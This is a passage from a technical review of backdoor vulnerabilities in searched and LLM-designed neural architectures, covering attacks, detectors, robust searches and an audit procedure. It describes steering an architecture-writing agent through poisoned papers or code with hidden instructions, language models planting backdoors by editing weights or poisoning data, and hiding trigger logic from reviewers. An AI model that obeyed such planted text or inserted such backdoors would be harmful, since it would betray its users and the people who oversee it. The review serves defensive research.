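On the other hand, language models may propose designs close to what people already build. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) describes their proposals as biased towards a narrow set of patterns from their training data. Networks built from familiar patterns might be no more vulnerable than hand-designed ones. But if many companies designed their networks with similar language models, those networks might share weaknesses, and an attacker could reuse one trigger against several of them. The searched networks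 in the 2021 study tended to fail on the same images, perhaps for a similar reason.

The system by Jeong and colleagues would be a convenient place to start testing. Its search can insert skip connections, a possible risk factor, between the modules that the language model wrote. The code is public, and the system has produced a classifier for CIFAR-100, one of the datasets in both studies by Pang and colleagues. A researcher could train that classifier and a few hand-designed ones to similar accuracy, then run the same backdoor attacks on all of them.

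Testing the language-model designs would take more work, because the image attacks don't transfer directly. Xu and colleagues have published all 105 of their architectures, so researchers could train several on the same poisoned text and compare how readily they learn the trigger.

A trigger detector in one of these layers would have the same problem as one inside an image cell. Learned weights turn each token into a list of numbers before it reaches the layer, so the designer can't know which numbers will represent a particular word. A layer could still recognise a pattern that doesn't depend on the weights, such as one token repeated many times, because identical tokens start out with identical lists. No one seems to have tried this in a language model whose architecture was found by search.

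Such a detector might be hard to spot. The strongest ASI-Arch designs send information along several paths and use gates to set how much each path contributes for a given input. A reviewer would have little reason to suspect another conditional path in such a network.

### Attacking an agent through what it reads

An attacker can influence an agent's designs without access to the agent if it takes ideas from material that outsiders can write. ASI-Arch draws on about 150 summaries taken from roughly 100 papers. After each experiment, the system looks up the three summaries that best match the design's shortcomings and gives them to the Researcher agent. A language model classified the origin of the design ideas and traced 51.7% of them to this collection. For the 105 best architectures, the share was 48.6%.

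The attacker would want to get a paper into the collection and write it to match a common problem, so that the system retrieved it often. That would be difficult with ASI-Arch, whose collection consists of influential papers, but easier with an agent that searches the internet. The text might recommend a vulnerable architecture, or include hidden instructions for the agent or the model that scores its designs.

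Code is a more direct route. The method in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* extracts reusable modules from arbitrary source code and combines them into new networks. If one of the source projects contained a trigger detector, the search could pick it up by chance, provided the detector stayed connected to the raw input. Ma and colleagues imagined something similar for their modified network. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tries to steer an architecture-writing agent towards a backdoor through papers, code or packages.

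An attacker who gained control of an agent would often have easier options than designing a backdoor-prone architecture. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports that language models can plant targeted backdoors by editing a network's weights, largely without harming its normal performance. The tests covered a simple network for handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a language model of half a billion parameters that sorted news articles. An agent that also prepares the training data, as in ASI-Evolve, could poison that data instead.

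The architecture matters more if the agent only writes code and a separate, trusted process trains the network. This separation is sensible because it keeps the agent from editing the weights. But it also leaves the code as the agent's main way to do harm, so a person or another tool should read the code.

### Incidents and official guidance

No attacker is known to have exploited a backdoor-prone searched architecture in a deployed system. The nearest thing to field evidence comes from Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI. Childress and colleagues report that it examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and raised 352,000 findings across 51,700 models. That total covers all kinds of unsafe or suspicious findings, and the survey gives no separate count of possible architectural backdoors.

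One flagged file, SoccerTwos.onnx, carried the label "contains architectural backdoor". Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches in the flagged models, so some or all may be harmless. The scanner looks for suspicious structures, so it would probably not flag an EVAS cell.

The survey's confirmed incidents involved ordinary malicious software, such as the PyTorch hijack and the malware found in Hugging Face models in February 2024, as one would expect if attackers prefer simpler methods. The lack of known attacks on vulnerable architectures is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary misclassification.

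No official guidance appears to discuss searched architectures specifically, but some covers AI supply chains more generally. A 2024 guide to secure development for generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends tracking where a model and its components came from, including the libraries and pipelines that produced it (SP 800-218A). A search program or an architecture-writing agent would seem to count as part of such a pipeline.

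A useful record of how an architecture was designed would name the search program, the search space, the data and the score the search optimized. If an AI agent designed the architecture, the record would also name the agent's underlying model and the sources it read. These details would help an investigator trace a tampered architecture, but they wouldn't reveal one that is backdoor-prone by accident, because there would be no tampering to find.

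## Making searches safer and testing what they produce

Nobody has yet built an architecture search that reliably avoids backdoor-prone designs. The one direct attempt, in the 2021 study, made a backdoor attack less successful but didn't stop it, and it made another attack more damaging. Newer searches for robust networks aim to resist adversarial examples, not backdoors. For now, someone who is unsure about an architecture will probably learn more by testing it with attacks before adopting it.

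### Deeper cells and fewer skip connections

Pang and colleagues linked the vulnerability of searched networks to shallow cells and too many skip connections, so they tried changing both. A designer can make cells deeper by rewiring them or by evaluating candidates after more training. DARTS, for example, could take five training steps instead of one before each change to the scores, though this would slow the search.

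To get fewer skip connections, a designer can replace them with convolutions or multiply their score by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 during the search. Take a connection on which the skip connection scores 1.0 and the 3×3 convolution 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.7$ the skip connection drops to 0.7 and the convolution wins. (If the score is negative, the multiplication raises it, so a real program would need a different rule for that case.)

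Three variants of the DARTS cell were built, and each was attacked with TrojanNN on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how often the network assigned an adversarial image to the class it had ranked least likely.

| Cell | Backdoor ASR | Clean accuracy lost to the attack | Evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 86.7% |
| Deeper | 90.4% | 4.6 points | 72.7% |
| Convolutions instead of skip connections | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 75.0% |
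| Both changes | 84.2% | 4.6 points | 65.6% |

Most of the drop in attack success rate (ASR) came from making the cell deeper. Replacing the skip connections lowered ASR by only 1 point in the original cell but by 6 in the deeper one, perhaps because the attack almost always worked on the original cell, which made any effect hard to see. The table gives one result per cell without error bars, so the 1-point drop may be due to chance. Even with both changes, the attack worked about five times in six.

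Pang and colleagues seem to have edited finished cells by hand, at least for the skip connections. Their experiment therefore shows that less vulnerable cells exist, but not that a modified search would find them.

The extra accuracy lost to the attack makes a backdoored model easier to notice, so it isn't much of a drawback for the victim. The more serious drawback is that random wrong labels in the training data harmed the modified cells more, especially the deeper ones. Pang and colleagues think deeper cells have more trouble fitting any data, so they learn the trigger less well but also have more trouble learning the correct labels when some labels are wrong.

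That is plausible, but it fits badly with their earlier explanation. They said that searched networks are vulnerable to wrong labels because they fit data too easily, yet here the cells that fit data less easily suffer more. Both could be true if the damage is smallest at some intermediate ease of fitting, but four cells are too few to show that.

### Searches for robust networks

Researchers have since put much more work into searches for networks that resist adversarial examples. Some of these searches use adversarial training, in which a network learns from misleading images computed against it during training. Others score an architecture's robustness before any training.

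*TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach. Its R-Score uses only a network's initial weights and combines two measurements. Linear activation capability reflects how sensitive the network is to small changes in an image, and feature consistency reflects how stable its internal signals are overall. The search took about half an hour of GPU time (0.02 GPU days) in a space of roughly 10^20 networks. *Zero-cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed a score based on an upper limit on the loss under attack.

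The supplement to *TRNAS* reports 20 repeated searches, unusually thorough for this field. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the chosen networks averaged 85.9% clean accuracy and 53.0% under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best published result for Feng and colleagues' method was 52.8% under attack. The 0.2-point difference is smaller than the 0.4-point standard deviation across the 20 searches, so the main advantage of TRNAS may be speed.

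A second test used a benchmark of 15,625 adversarially trained networks, which appears to cover the same cells as the EVAS search space. TRNAS found the best cell, with 48.1% accuracy under the stronger of two multi-step attacks. But SWAP, a search method not designed to improve robustness, reached 47.2%, slightly ahead of Feng and colleagues' method at 47.0%.

The R-Score tends to rank convolutions above pooling and small convolutions above large ones. The EVAS cell has five small convolutions, one skip connection and no pooling, so these rankings alone wouldn't exclude it.

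Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, evolved whole networks instead of repeated cells. They trained each candidate normally for 10 to 30 minutes, because adversarial training would make it hard to tell what the architecture contributed. They then scored it by

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \times A}{C + \beta^2 A}$$

where $C$ is clean accuracy and $A$ is the share of correctly classified images that the network still gets right under attack. They set $\beta$ to 4, which strongly favours clean accuracy. The best candidate had $C = 0.875$ and $A = 0.333$, for a score of 0.798. Ten more points of clean accuracy would have added 0.077 to the score, and ten more points of $A$ only 0.027.

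The score uses FGSM, an attack that changes the image in a single step. Valentim and colleagues chose it because stronger attacks would reduce $A$ to nearly zero for every candidate, so the search could not use it to choose between them. They then trained the winner and NSGA-Net, the existing design from which the evolution had started, ten times each. The attack rows give $A$.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | NERO-Net, normal training | NSGA-Net, normal training | NERO-Net, adversarial training | NSGA-Net, adversarial training |
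|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.5% | 95.6% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| One step (FGSM) | 47.9% | 39.7% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| 20 steps (PGD) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 50.8% |
| AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks | – | – | 40.4% | 47.1% |

The search improved resistance to the attack it used for scoring, but a 20-step attack still fooled the normally trained network almost every time. After adversarial training, the new design did worse than the one it evolved from, but it did about 10 points better against strong attacks with a different limit on the size of the change. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the training settings suited NSGA-Net better because their network has eight times as many weights.

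Both projects tested adversarial examples, and neither seems to have tested backdoors.

### Why this robustness may not carry over

The NERO-Net results suggest that a robust architecture is unlikely to stop EVAS. In EVAS, the victim trains normally and the attacker trains a trigger generator over many steps, which is closer to the 20-step attack than to the single-step one. Triggers can also change pixels far more than either of those attacks allows.

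Poisoning is a separate problem because the attacker changes what the network learns. The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns adversarial training rather than architecture. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several earlier studies which found that making networks robust to some adversarial attacks may make them more vulnerable to backdoors. One possible reason is that a robust network ignores faint patterns and relies more on strong, consistent ones, such as a visible trigger.

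*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports the opposite on MNIST's handwritten digits. With normal training, an X-shaped trigger worked every time, even when the attacker poisoned only 5% of the data. With adversarial training, it worked at most 5% of the time. The network also made more errors on its training data as the poisoned share grew, which suggests that it wasn't learning the poisoned images.

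The kind of change used in adversarial training may explain much of the disagreement. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) finds that protection depends on the kind of change, and that several kinds of adversarial training easily defeat WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger slightly warps the image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes a similar pattern in networks that nobody had poisoned, where moderate adversarial training cut the success of one subtle whole-image trigger to 20% but patch triggers still worked more than 70% of the time.

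A robust search would therefore need to include backdoors in its score to support any claim about backdoor robustness. This would take a lot of compute, since each candidate would need poisoned training or its own trigger generator.

### What a backdoor detector can see

Another option is to leave the search alone and check the result. Most backdoor detectors examine a trained model, and some learn from examples of clean and backdoored models. The detectors that learn this way often fail on architectures missing from the examples. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector built to avoid this failure.

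ARCGEN sends a set of learned query images to the suspect model and collects the probabilities it returns. Extra layers process these probabilities so that models with the same backdoor give similar outputs whatever their architecture. During training, a second network predicts the architecture from these outputs, and the extra layers are trained to make its predictions wrong. For CIFAR-10, the training examples were 256 clean and 256 backdoored models for each of three architectures.

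The experiments used 16,896 models in total. On CIFAR-10 models with patch backdoors, ARCGEN had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 for the three familiar architectures and 0.75 to 0.88 for three unfamiliar ones. MNTD, an older detector, scored 0.52 to 0.58 on the unfamiliar ones, little better than guessing. ARCGEN's weakest results were on traffic signs, where it scored 0.57 and 0.62 against two attacks on EfficientNetB0, another unfamiliar architecture.

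ARCGEN would probably miss an EVAS network. Every backdoored example came from poisoned training, and the detector learned to classify cleanly trained models as harmless. It also learned to ignore differences due to architecture, which are all that distinguish an EVAS network from an ordinary one. The detector might still flag an EVAS network if the cell responds unusually strongly to the query images, but the tests included no searched cells.

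The detector is more useful when a supplier provides trained weights, because it needs only the model's outputs and works better than earlier methods on unfamiliar layouts. Someone who trains an architecture on clean data needs a test that attacks the architecture itself.

### An audit a user could run

An audit can follow the EVAS experiment by Pang and colleagues, whose code is public, with repeated runs and a limit on the size of the trigger:

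1. Train the candidate and a standard network of similar accuracy on the same clean data, using at least five random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training) for each.
2. Train a trigger generator against each trained network. Let every generator change the same share of the pixels, such as 5%, and continue until its success rate stops rising, so that the result depends less on how quickly a generator learns.
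3. Apply each generator to 1,000 test images that don't already belong to the target class, and record the ASR.
4. Compare the averages for the two architectures, and repeat with a few other target classes.

If the true ASR is 60%, testing 1,000 images gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. This covers only the luck of which images the user tested. It says nothing about how the result would change with another seed, which gives a different classifier and a different generator. Suppose the audit produced these invented results:

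| Architecture | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 78% | 85% | 80% | 74% | 83% | 80% | 4.3 points |
| Standard network | 61% | 55% | 66% | 58% | 60% | 60% | 4.1 points |

The difference is 20 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{4.3^2/5 + 4.1^2/5} \approx 2.7$ points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. A difference of 5 points would be less than two standard errors and would be inconclusive. The user would need about a dozen runs of each architecture to have a good chance of confirming a difference that small.

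Testing 10,000 images instead of 1,000 would hardly help. It would reduce the sampling error to 0.5 points, but the spread between runs would only fall from about 4.2 points to 4.0. A user who ran each architecture only once could not estimate that spread.

Nobody has published how much results vary for this attack. In the NERO-Net tests, accuracy under the one-step attack had a standard deviation of only 1.1 to 1.2 points across ten seeds. An audit also trains a new generator each time, so its results will probably vary more.

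With little extra work, the user can also test whether a generator fitted to one network works on others with the same architecture. This matters because a supplier who publishes only an architecture has to fit the generator to their own copy. With five runs, trying each generator on the other four networks gives 20 pairs per architecture, whereas Pang and colleagues reported a single retrained network for each architecture and dataset.

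How vulnerable a candidate architecture looks depends heavily on which standard network it is compared with. In earlier tests of ordinary CIFAR-10 models, input-aware triggers worked about 75% of the time on VGG networks and 51% on ResNets. A candidate at 75% would look alarming next to a ResNet but normal next to a VGG, so it is safer to compare it with both.

The audit doesn't measure how easily the candidate learns a backdoor from poisoned data, which needs a separate test with a small share of stamped training images. The test should use a fairly weak attack, since strong ones succeed on nearly every network. The audit could also miss a hand-built trigger detector that responds only to a secret pattern. Someone reading the code might spot an extra path from the input image to the end of the network, but Childress and colleagues warn that an attacker can spread the trigger logic over several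 layers so that no single part looks malicious.

### Two untested ideas

The first untested idea is to use the EVAS score as a warning. The score takes little computation, so a search could calculate it for every candidate and discard the lowest-scoring tenth, or a user could run the full audit only on architectures with low scores. This might reduce accuracy only slightly, because Pang and colleagues found only a weak link between the score and clean accuracy.

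Most warnings would probably be false. Suppose one architecture in 100 is unusually vulnerable, and the warning catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 architectures, it would flag 8 vulnerable ones and 99 others. An audit could then identify the vulnerable ones, so the score may be useful as a first filter. But an attacker who knew about the filter could look for a vulnerable architecture with an ordinary score. The strong correlation that Pang and colleagues report between the score and attack success rate suggests that such architectures are uncommon, but doesn't rule them out. The score may also not work outside the small NATS-Bench space.

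The second untested idea is to swap one operation before training. Changing the size of any one convolution in the EVAS cell lowered its ASR by 27 to 39 points, apparently even with a new generator for the changed cell. In the second most vulnerable of the cell's 32 variants, each of the five possible swaps also lowered the ASR, by 13 to 27 points. The attacker's original generator might do even worse, since it was fitted to a different layout.

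However, those two cells were the extremes of their group, so almost any change was likely to bring them closer to the average. For a cell picked at random from the 32, a random swap makes no difference on average, because each swap that lowers the ASR raises it by the same amount when reversed. The least vulnerable of the 32 cells, with an ASR of 48.5%, is one swap away from the most vulnerable, at 87.1%. A user who swapped a random operation in the least vulnerable cell as a precaution would have a one-in-five chance of producing the most vulnerable one.

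Swapping therefore makes sense mainly for a cell that has done badly in an audit, and the user should audit the new version too. An attacker who expected swaps could look for a cell whose close variants are all vulnerable, though nobody has checked whether such a cell exists.
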